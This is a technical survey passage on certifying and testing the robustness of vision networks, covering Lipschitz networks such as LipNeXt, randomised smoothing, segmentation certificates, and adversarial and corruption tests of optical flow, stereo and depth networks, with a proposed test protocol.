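Ordinary gradient steps do not keep a matrix orthogonal. One remedy penalizes the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, but this makes W only approximately orthogonal and so loses the strict guarantee. Another is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, this formula always gives a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. Convolutions are harder to keep orthogonal. Some methods move them to the frequency domain, where a convolution becomes a separate small matrix for each frequency, but this adds two Fourier transforms to every layer.

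The activation function also matters. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it loses part of the signal by discarding negative values. Suppose the network should compute |x|. A first layer with a constant of 1 can produce the pair x/√2 and −x/√2. ReLUs keep only the positive value, |x|/√2, and a last layer with weights of 1/√2 turns it into |x|/2, which has half the intended slope. An activation that sorts each pair only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector. It outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give exactly |x|. Skip connections also solve the problem, since x − 2·max(x, 0) equals −|x|.

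Training must still produce large margins, or the certified radii will be valid but close to zero. A common method subtracts √2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which trains the network to score the correct class above the others by enough to certify the radius ε. More training images also help. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

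### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks used to be small and did poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion weights by making orthogonal layers faster to train and replacing convolutions with shifts.

To keep a weight matrix orthogonal, they multiply it at each training step by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. For very small steps, they approximate the exponential by I + A + A²/2. In two dimensions, the largest step for which they use this approximation stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million. After each pass through the data, they replace the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

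LipNeXt uses shifts because of a theorem about convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the image border. Such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and perhaps flip its sign. Each LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one position (some up, some down, some left and some right), and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

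The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii, all in per cent. The largest networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
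| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 million | no | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 million | no | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger network is more accurate on clean images but has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

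For ImageNet, they trained separate networks for a small radius and a large one.

| Weights | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At radius 1, the best earlier result listed is 14.2%, from a network with 51 million weights. The improvement at 36/255 is smaller than it first appears, because BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million weights, reached 37.6% without generated images and 40.7% with them. On CIFAR-10, the smallest LipNeXt beats a BRONet of similar size by only 0.6 points at 36/255. Much of the progress therefore seems to come from being able to train larger networks. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%,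 while quadrupling its depth raised accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### Certificates for depth and other regression outputs

If a regressor has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of norm ε changes its output by at most Lε. Its error under attack is therefore at most its clean error plus Lε, and this bound does not require a margin.

An accurate depth network may, however, need a large Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network takes a grey image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1 and outputs a depth in metres for each pixel. Two such images differ by at most 100 in the Euclidean norm. With a constant of 1, their depth maps also differ by at most 100, or 1 metre per pixel if the difference is spread evenly. To distinguish a scene 5 metres away from one 25 metres away, the network needs a constant of at least 20. For a perturbation of norm 0.1, the bound then allows an error of 2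 centimetres at every pixel or 2 metres at a single pixel. For a perturbation of 8/255 in every pixel, it allows an error of 63 metres at a single pixel.

### Semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so each pixel has its own margin and certified radius, but an attacker has one budget for the whole image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses this shared budget to obtain a stronger certificate. Suppose ten pixels have a certified radius of 0.05 each and the budget is 0.1. An attacker might be able to change the predicted class of any one of them. Changing n of them moves the scores by at least 0.05√n in total, which exceeds 0.1 when n is 5, so at most four can change. For unequal radii, the algorithm sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squared radii, starting with the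 smallest, until the sum exceeds the squared budget.

Massena and colleagues compared a Lipschitz network with randomised smoothing of an ordinary network on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Pixels on which the smoothed network abstained count as errors.

| Radius | Method | Forward passes | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.80 |
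| 0.1 | Smoothing | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.48 |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.13 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.34 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.84 |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster, but smoothing certifies more pixels when it has enough samples. Most of the smoothing time goes to work other than the forward passes, including a statistical test for each pixel, so 120 passes take hardly longer than 60.

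Certified pixel accuracy can be above 80% even when results on small objects are so weak that almost every pedestrian could be missed. For the "person" class, Massena and colleagues computed the intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. It is 47.37% on clean images, but the guaranteed value falls to 31.76% at a radius of 0.01 and to 3.83% at 0.1.

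The Lipschitz constraint also reduces accuracy. When trained for accuracy alone, the Lipschitz version of their network scored 51.80% for intersection over union averaged across classes, compared with 64.55% for the ordinary version. Its margins were still too small for useful certificates, so the networks they certified were even less accurate.

### Attention layers

LipNeXt and the segmentation networks avoid attention, the main component of transformers. An attention layer replaces each token, such as an image patch, with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on the tokens.

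A simple attention layer has no Lipschitz constant that covers all inputs. Suppose its input is two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each a single number. To compute the first output, the layer gives them weights proportional to exp(x₁²) and exp(x₁x₂). At x₁ = 0, the slope of that output with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4, which is 1.5 if x₂ is 2 and 100.5 if x₂ is 20. The slope has no upper limit because x₂ can be arbitrarily large.

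Real images have limited pixel values, so attention has a local Lipschitz constant on them. Luo and colleagues list several bounds on this constant, which grow with the number of tokens and the size of the input. For 196 tokens and weight matrices scaled to norm 1, one of these bounds is about 54 when the input norm is at most 1 and about 4,850 when it is at most 10. Dividing a margin by such numbers gives a very small certified radius, especially after several layers. Other designs replace the dot product in attention with a function that has a known constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

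### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. It defines a new classifier that returns the class the original would choose most often if Gaussian noise were added to the image. In practice, the algorithm estimates this by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and note the most frequent class, A.
2. Classify a much larger set of fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
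3. Compute a lower confidence limit p_A for the probability of A, and use 1 − p_A as the upper limit p_B for any other class.
4. If p_A is above ½, return A with its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019, is

(σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two terms are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

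A flat decision boundary shows where the formula comes from. If the boundary is 1.16 away and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, so the noise crosses it 1% of the time. The formula gives the exact distance in this flat case. Brau and colleagues explain the general case as a Lipschitz bound. For any original network, Φ⁻¹ of each class probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The score of A can fall, and the score of B can rise, no faster than this, so the gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ.

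The same bound applies to a smoothed depth network. Suppose depths range from 0 to 80 metres, the average prediction over the noise is 20 metres and σ is 0.5. If we use 20/80 as the probability, the average must stay between 15.3 and 25.4 metres under any perturbation of norm 0.1. The bound needs no restriction on the network, but it is too wide for many uses.

### Denoisers, sample sizes and confidence

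More noise can give a larger radius, but only if the network still recognises the noisy images. To help it do so, one can train the classifier on noisy images, or put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smooth the two together. The smoothing theorem applies to any function, so this denoiser does not need the Lipschitz constraint that image reconstruction methods impose on their denoisers. If it adds a false detail, the vote may become less clear and the radius smaller, but the certificate remains valid. Hu and colleagues note that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have improved results further when used as denoisers.

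Because the algorithm estimates probabilities from samples, even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. The table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5 when the certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

| Unanimous votes | Lower limit for p_A | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

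If one forward pass takes 5 milliseconds, 10,000 passes take 50 seconds. Hu and colleagues object that this running time has limited most tests to 1,000 images or fewer, and that even a 0.1% error rate is unacceptable in security-critical uses. The error rate is fairly easy to reduce, because when the vote is unanimous, lowering it from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius.

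A deterministic certificate can also be wrong if the software computes the Lipschitz constant incorrectly. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If they stop early, the constant is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis that found exploitable errors in a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than it had left uncertified. They also caution that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its certificates depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

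### Comparing certificates across norms

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255. The table converts between the two norms for three image sizes.

| Image | Values | Euclidean length of 8/255 everywhere | Change per value covered by radius 36/255 | Change per value covered by radius 1 |
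| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.65/255 | 4.6/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.09/255 | 0.66/255 |
| Cityscapes, 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 55.6 | 0.02/255 | 0.14/255 |

The Cityscapes certificate for a radius of 0.1 covers a change of 0.1, or 25 brightness levels, in a single value, but only one seventieth of a level if the change affects every value equally.

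For the same reason, smoothing with Gaussian noise is weak for max-norm budgets on large images. To certify 8/255 on an ImageNet image with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. Improving this conversion requires more information about the network, because its decision boundary may be flat and meet every pixel axis at the same angle. In that case, the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary changes every value by the same amount.

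Converting a Euclidean certificate into a max-norm one can still be useful on small images. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.95/255 per value, and the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of the images at that radius. The best network in the previous section certified 66.04% at a max-norm budget of 2/255, but it was about nine points less accurate on clean images and needed a much slower verifier. The two networks also differ greatly in size and training data. The reverse conversion is much less useful, because a max-norm certificate for 2/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 2/255.

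Certified accuracy also remains well below accuracy under attack when perturbations are measured in the Euclidean norm. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model reaches 87.28% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt reaches a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

### Choosing between the routes

If a certificate must be ready within a tenth of a second and the budget is Euclidean, a Lipschitz network is the natural choice. It must be trained from scratch for that budget and will probably be less accurate than an ordinary network. It is best to fix the required radius before training. Hu and colleagues set the largest radius in training to 1.5 times the one they wanted to certify, and on ImageNet their network for radius 1 was 16 points less accurate on clean images than their network for radius 36/255.

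Smoothing is more practical than constraining the architecture if the network already exists, contains attention layers or is available only through its outputs. The application must tolerate the delay of thousands of forward passes and a stated probability of error. The deployed system must use the smoothed classifier, because the certificate does not cover the original network's prediction on the clean image.

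For max-norm budgets on small images, convex relaxation with branch and bound can check robustness directly. At 8/255 per value on images of ImageNet size or larger, none of the three methods currently provides a useful certificate for a general classifier, so the practical alternative is to test with strong attacks. Attacks are also a good way to check a certifier. If an attack changes the label within a radius certified by a Lipschitz method, either the Lipschitz constant or the software is wrong.

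## Testing optical flow, stereo and depth networks

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. Optical flow, stereo and depth networks output a motion vector, disparity or depth at every pixel, and almost any change to the image alters these values slightly. The tester therefore has to choose how to measure the change in output, what to compare the output with and, for a targeted attack, which wrong output to aim for. Proofs of robustness are little help so far, because Lipschitz bounds for regression can still allow errors of metres at a single pixel.

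### Endpoint error and its reference

The usual measure for optical flow is the endpoint error. If one field gives a pixel the motion (u, v) and another gives it (u′, v′), the endpoint error at that pixel is

√((u − u′)² + (v − v′)²)

and tests report the average over the image. An average of 1.2 can mean an error of 1.2 at every pixel or an error of 60 on 2% of the image, so benchmarks also report the share of the image where the error exceeds 1. For stereo, the average absolute difference in disparity plays the same role.

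The second field can be the true motion or the network's prediction for the unperturbed frames. Suppose a point moves 10 pixels to the right, and two networks predict its motion with and without a perturbation.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean prediction | 10 | 2 |
| Prediction under perturbation | 13 | 3 |
| Error against the truth under perturbation | 3 | 7 |
| Rise in error | 3 | −1 |
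| Shift from the clean prediction | 3 | 1 |

Network A performs better when the perturbed predictions are compared with the ground truth, but network B performs better when they are compared with the predictions on clean inputs. The perturbation reduces B's error relative to the ground truth.

Real networks show a similar reversal. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, pasted an adversarial patch covering about 5% of the image into KITTI street scenes. With the patch at the worst location, the error of RAFT, which refines its estimate repeatedly, rose from 5.86 to 9.01, while the error of SPyNet, a small network, rose from 24.26 to 25.84. RAFT's error rose twice as much as SPyNet's, but RAFT was still far more accurate under attack.

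Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, argue for measuring robustness as the shift between the clean and perturbed predictions. Comparing with the ground truth mixes robustness with accuracy, and the true motion between two frames is unknown after an attacker has altered them. By the triangle inequality, the error under perturbation is at most the clean error plus the shift. But a large shift need not raise the error. For example, if a stationary point's predicted motion changes from 3 pixels right to 3 pixels left, the shift is 6 pixels but the error stays at 3. It is therefore best to report both shift and error where the ground truth is available.

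### Patch attacks on networks and on energy methods

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues were the first to attack optical flow networks (*Attacking Optical Flow*, 2019). They optimised one patch, covering less than 1% of the image, against FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together. They then tested it on five networks and two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow, using KITTI scenes in which the patch moved as if attached to a fixed object. The table gives the average endpoint error against the true motion.

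| Method | Type | Patch optimised against it | Clean | With patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder network | no | 14.56 | 86.12 |
| FlowNet2 | Encoder-decoder network | yes | 11.90 | 36.13 |
| PWC-Net | Coarse-to-fine network | yes | 11.03 | 11.01 |
| SPyNet | Coarse-to-fine network | no | 20.26 | 20.39 |
| Back2Future | Coarse-to-fine network | no | 17.49 | 17.44 |
| EpicFlow | Classical | no | 4.52 | 4.66 |
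| LDOF | Classical | no | 9.20 | 9.17 |

Most of FlowNetC's error occurred outside the patch. Excluding the patch region from the error calculation lowered the error only from 86.12 to 80.69, and the patch could affect up to half of the image. A printed copy also disrupted FlowNetC in a real scene, and the effect vanished when a person covered the copy.

This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether an explicit robust loss and smoothness prior protect against an adversarial patch at run time. They plausibly should, because in an energy method the patch's pixels appear only in their own data terms, a robust loss can bound each pixel's influence, and the patch affects distant pixels mainly through the prior. An encoder-decoder network lacks these restrictions, so the patch can affect any output whose receptive field contains it.

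But the result does not establish that minimising an energy protected the classical methods. The three coarse-to-fine networks were just as stable without minimising an energy at run time. PWC-Net was stable even though the patch had been optimised against it. Nobody optimised the patch against EpicFlow or LDOF, so their results come from a transferred attack, which is a weak test. The direct attacks by Darestani and colleagues harmed classical image reconstruction methods. The stability bound for smoothness priors does not cover optical flow.

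### Why FlowNetC fails

Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the encoder-decoder design made optical flow networks vulnerable to adversarial patches. Schrodi and colleagues found that FlowNetS, which has the same design, was much less vulnerable than FlowNetC. FlowNetS lacks FlowNetC's correlation layer, which compares features at each position in the first frame with features at nearby positions in the second. A patch covering 2% of the image raised FlowNetS's error from 14.33 to 17.35 and FlowNetC's from 11.50 to 52.66.

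Replacing the correlation layer's output in the attacked network with the output recorded without the attack reduced the error from 25.95 to 12.67. Replacing the signals on the path that bypasses this layer instead raised the error to 28.36.

The patches contain repeating patterns, so many positions match equally well. The same ambiguity arises when a striped surface slides along its stripes. Features in FlowNetC cover only 31 × 31 pixels of the image when the network compares them, so those inside a larger patch contain only the repeating pattern. The features cover 106 × 106 pixels in RAFT and 631 × 631 in PWC-Net. A plain, unoptimised repetitive pattern also raised FlowNetC's error, to 23.41 at the median location and 46.12 at the worst, which supports this explanation.

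The two studies got different results for FlowNet2. Ranjan and colleagues found that a patch covering about 2% of the image raised its error by 224%. Schrodi and colleagues measured a rise of only 23% at the same patch size, even though their figure is for the worst patch location. The errors without a patch also differ (11.90 and 10.07), so the set-ups were not identical.

### Small changes to the whole image

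Schmalfuss and colleagues allowed small changes to every pixel of both frames, rather than large changes to a few pixels as in a patch attack. They limited the Euclidean norm of the total change and, within that limit, looked for the change that brings the prediction closest to a chosen target. They state the limit as a root-mean-square change per colour value, so that it does not depend on the image size. In their main tests, the limit was 0.5% of the colour range, or about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels.

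When an attack tried to make RAFT predict no motion on KITTI, the predictions ended an average of 3.54 pixels from that target. With an unsuitable loss function, the attack failed completely and the distance was 32.37 pixels, which must be close to the average length of RAFT's clean motion vectors. The successful attack therefore removed about 89% of the predicted motion.

Schmalfuss and colleagues ranked five networks by accuracy and by how far the attack moved their predictions, on both KITTI and Sintel. RAFT and GMA, the most accurate, were among the least robust. SPyNet was the most robust and the least accurate, and FlowNet2 and PWC-Net fell in between. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

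The choice of target may exaggerate the gap. Completely erasing the motion changes each predicted vector by exactly its original length, so a network that underestimates motion cannot get a very bad score. Results for weaker attacks imply that SPyNet's clean motion vectors average at most about 17 pixels, roughly half of RAFT's. At the same budget, the attack left between 3.2 and 4.5 pixels of motion in each of the five networks' predictions, so none was robust in absolute terms.

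The attack loses most of its effect when the attacker cannot see the frames in advance and has to use one fixed perturbation for all of them. Such a perturbation moved the predictions of the network it was made for by only 2.3 to 3.8 pixels.

RAFT withstands adversarial patches fairly well but is among the most fragile networks when an attack makes small changes to the whole image, so robustness to one kind of attack is poor evidence of robustness to another.

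### RobustSpring and other corruption tests

A deployed camera will certainly encounter non-adversarial corruptions such as rain, noise and compression. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applies 20 corruptions, covering colour, blur, noise, image quality and weather, to the 2,000 stereo test frames of Spring, a rendered dataset. Where it makes sense, the corruptions are consistent over time, between the two cameras and in depth, so a snowflake follows one path through the scene and appears in both views. To make the corruptions comparable, *RobustSpring* adjusts their strength until a standard image-similarity index reaches a fixed value, with a lower value for noise.

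They tested nine optical flow models, six stereo models and two scene-flow models, which estimate motion in three dimensions. None had trained on Spring. The table shows results for the optical flow models. The clean error is measured against the true motion, and the other columns give the average shift from the clean prediction, all in pixels.

| Network | Clean error | Mean of 20 corruptions | Median of 20 | Gaussian noise | Rain |
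| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 16.73 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 4.70 | 8.60 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 5.70 | 19.99 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 6.56 | 11.13 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 1.39 | 2.81 | 33.00 |
| SPyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 2.22 | 18.20 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 7.43 | 42.41 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 1.33 | 63.71 |
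| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.77 | 2.79 | 40.18 |

The ranking depends on whether one takes the mean or the median over the corruptions. FlowNet2 is second to last by the mean and third by the median, because rain and snow make up 74% of its total. The ranking also depends on the error measure. SEA-RAFT and GMFlow have almost the same mean shift, but 18% of the image moves by more than one pixel for SEA-RAFT, compared with 41% for GMFlow.

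Accurate networks tended to be somewhat more robust here, whereas Schmalfuss and colleagues found the opposite under attack. Oei and colleagues explain that weather dominates the average, and that accurate networks' errors stay close to the raindrops or snowflakes instead of spreading over the background. Accurate networks were still relatively sensitive to noise.

Raindrops really do move, so a network that tracks them is arguably not making a mistake. Oei and colleagues therefore left out every pixel that the rain had altered, about 90% of the image, and the scores changed by at most 5%. They also compared the noise results with results on the noisiest tenth of real KITTI frames. Networks that were relatively robust on RobustSpring were also relatively robust on those frames, except for FlowFormer, which did better on KITTI than expected.

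The stereo results vary even more. For one version of the LEAStereo network, a change in brightness shifted the predicted disparity by 1.3 pixels on average, while Gaussian noise shifted it by 81.

In *Towards Dependable Optical Flow*, Yi, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested 33 model variants on real video instead of rendered scenes, using 24 simulated corruptions at five strengths. They measured both how far the predicted flow shifted and how much its error rose. Seven of the corruptions make the two frames inconsistent with each other, for example by overexposing only one of them. Corruptions that destroy local structure, such as strong JPEG compression or spatter on the lens, did more harm than global changes such as fog or altered colour saturation. Fine-tuning a network on the kind of scenes it would be tested on did not guarantee better relative robustness.

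### Physical tests on stereo and depth networks

An attack on a real camera must work despite changes in viewpoint, lighting and distance. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) covered an entire vehicle with a printed texture and tested five stereo networks. Their main measure is the share of the vehicle's pixels whose predicted depth clearly differs from the surrounding background's. In simulation, the texture reduced this share from 57–79% to 6–8%, so the vehicle almost disappeared from the depth map. In 300 real image pairs of a 1:30 scale model, the share fell from 40–56% to 7–10%.

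Zhao and colleagues also connected the networks to Apollo, an open-source driving system. The simulated car hit the altered vehicle in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the network. It never hit an ordinary vehicle or one covered in random noise, so an unusual paint job alone does not explain the collisions. The driving tests were all simulated, though other tests used real cameras.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang et al., 2026) examines how small scratches on a camera lens or its cover affect depth estimation from a single image. The scratches produce streaks when a bright light shines on them. On recorded driving scenes with simulated streaks, the networks estimated vehicles to be up to 32% closer or 36% farther away than they were. Real scratched covers also caused depth errors well above normal fluctuation. The streaks also affected 3D object detection, but He and colleagues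 did not test planning or control. They cite earlier attacks that altered the scene instead of the camera and caused average depth errors of more than 6 metres in real driving video.

Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, projected light onto objects in a 1:12 scale model of a room. The light reduced the target object's depth difference from the background, as estimated by the small version of Depth Anything v2, a recent general-purpose depth network, to an average of 31% of its original value. The projected light was clearly visible, and the experiment did not include a robot or vehicle.

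### Defences and their cost

The best-measured defence for optical flow follows from the diagnosis of FlowNetC. Schrodi and colleagues added layers before the correlation step, so that each feature covers 103 × 103 pixels instead of 31 × 31, and adopted RAFT's training procedure. With the unoptimised repetitive patch covering 2% of the image, the error at the worst location was 13.08, compared with 46.12 for the original network. The error on clean images also fell, from 11.50 to 9.95. The new training procedure may account for part of these gains. The only evident drawback is a deeper network. The defence probably does not protect against small changes to the whole image, because RAFT already has a large receptive field and is still vulnerable to them.

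Another defence is to detect the patch, remove it and fill the gap before computing the flow. Oei and colleagues cite work showing that specialised optimisation may overcome such defences. Schrodi and colleagues mention that Wong, Mundhra and Soatto made stereo networks more robust by training them on attacked images.

### A test protocol

Testing should start with common corruptions such as rain, because they require no access to the network's gradients and can make it fail without an attacker. The test should use frames from the intended camera and apply each corruption at several strengths. The results should cover each corruption separately as well as the median, and include both the change from the clean prediction and, where ground truth is available, the increase in error.

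The tester should next run attacks adapted to the complete system, including any filter, smoothing layer or energy minimisation, and report the norm, budget and target, and whether the perturbation was made for one frame or for all of them. It is better to test several budgets, because masked gradients are a likely cause if the shift hardly grows with the budget. Schmalfuss and colleagues used five, from 0.05% to 5% of the colour range. At least two targets are advisable, since erasing the motion is an easy test for a network that underestimates it. Patches need a separate test at many positions, because a patch can look harmless at the median position but do harm at the worst one.

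The third step is to break the error down by region. If a car fills 2% of the image and its predicted distance jumps from 10 to 40 metres, the average depth error rises by only 0.6 metres, which a reader could easily miss in a table of averages. Separate errors for vehicles, pedestrians, object outlines and the area outside any patch would show the problem.

Finally, the tester should run the system that uses the network's output, with its other sensors connected, first in simulation and then under controlled real conditions. The tests should measure outcomes such as collisions, unnecessary braking or lost position, and each altered run needs a matching unaltered run. If thirty runs produce no collisions, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only collision rates above about 10%, so ruling out lower rates takes more runs.
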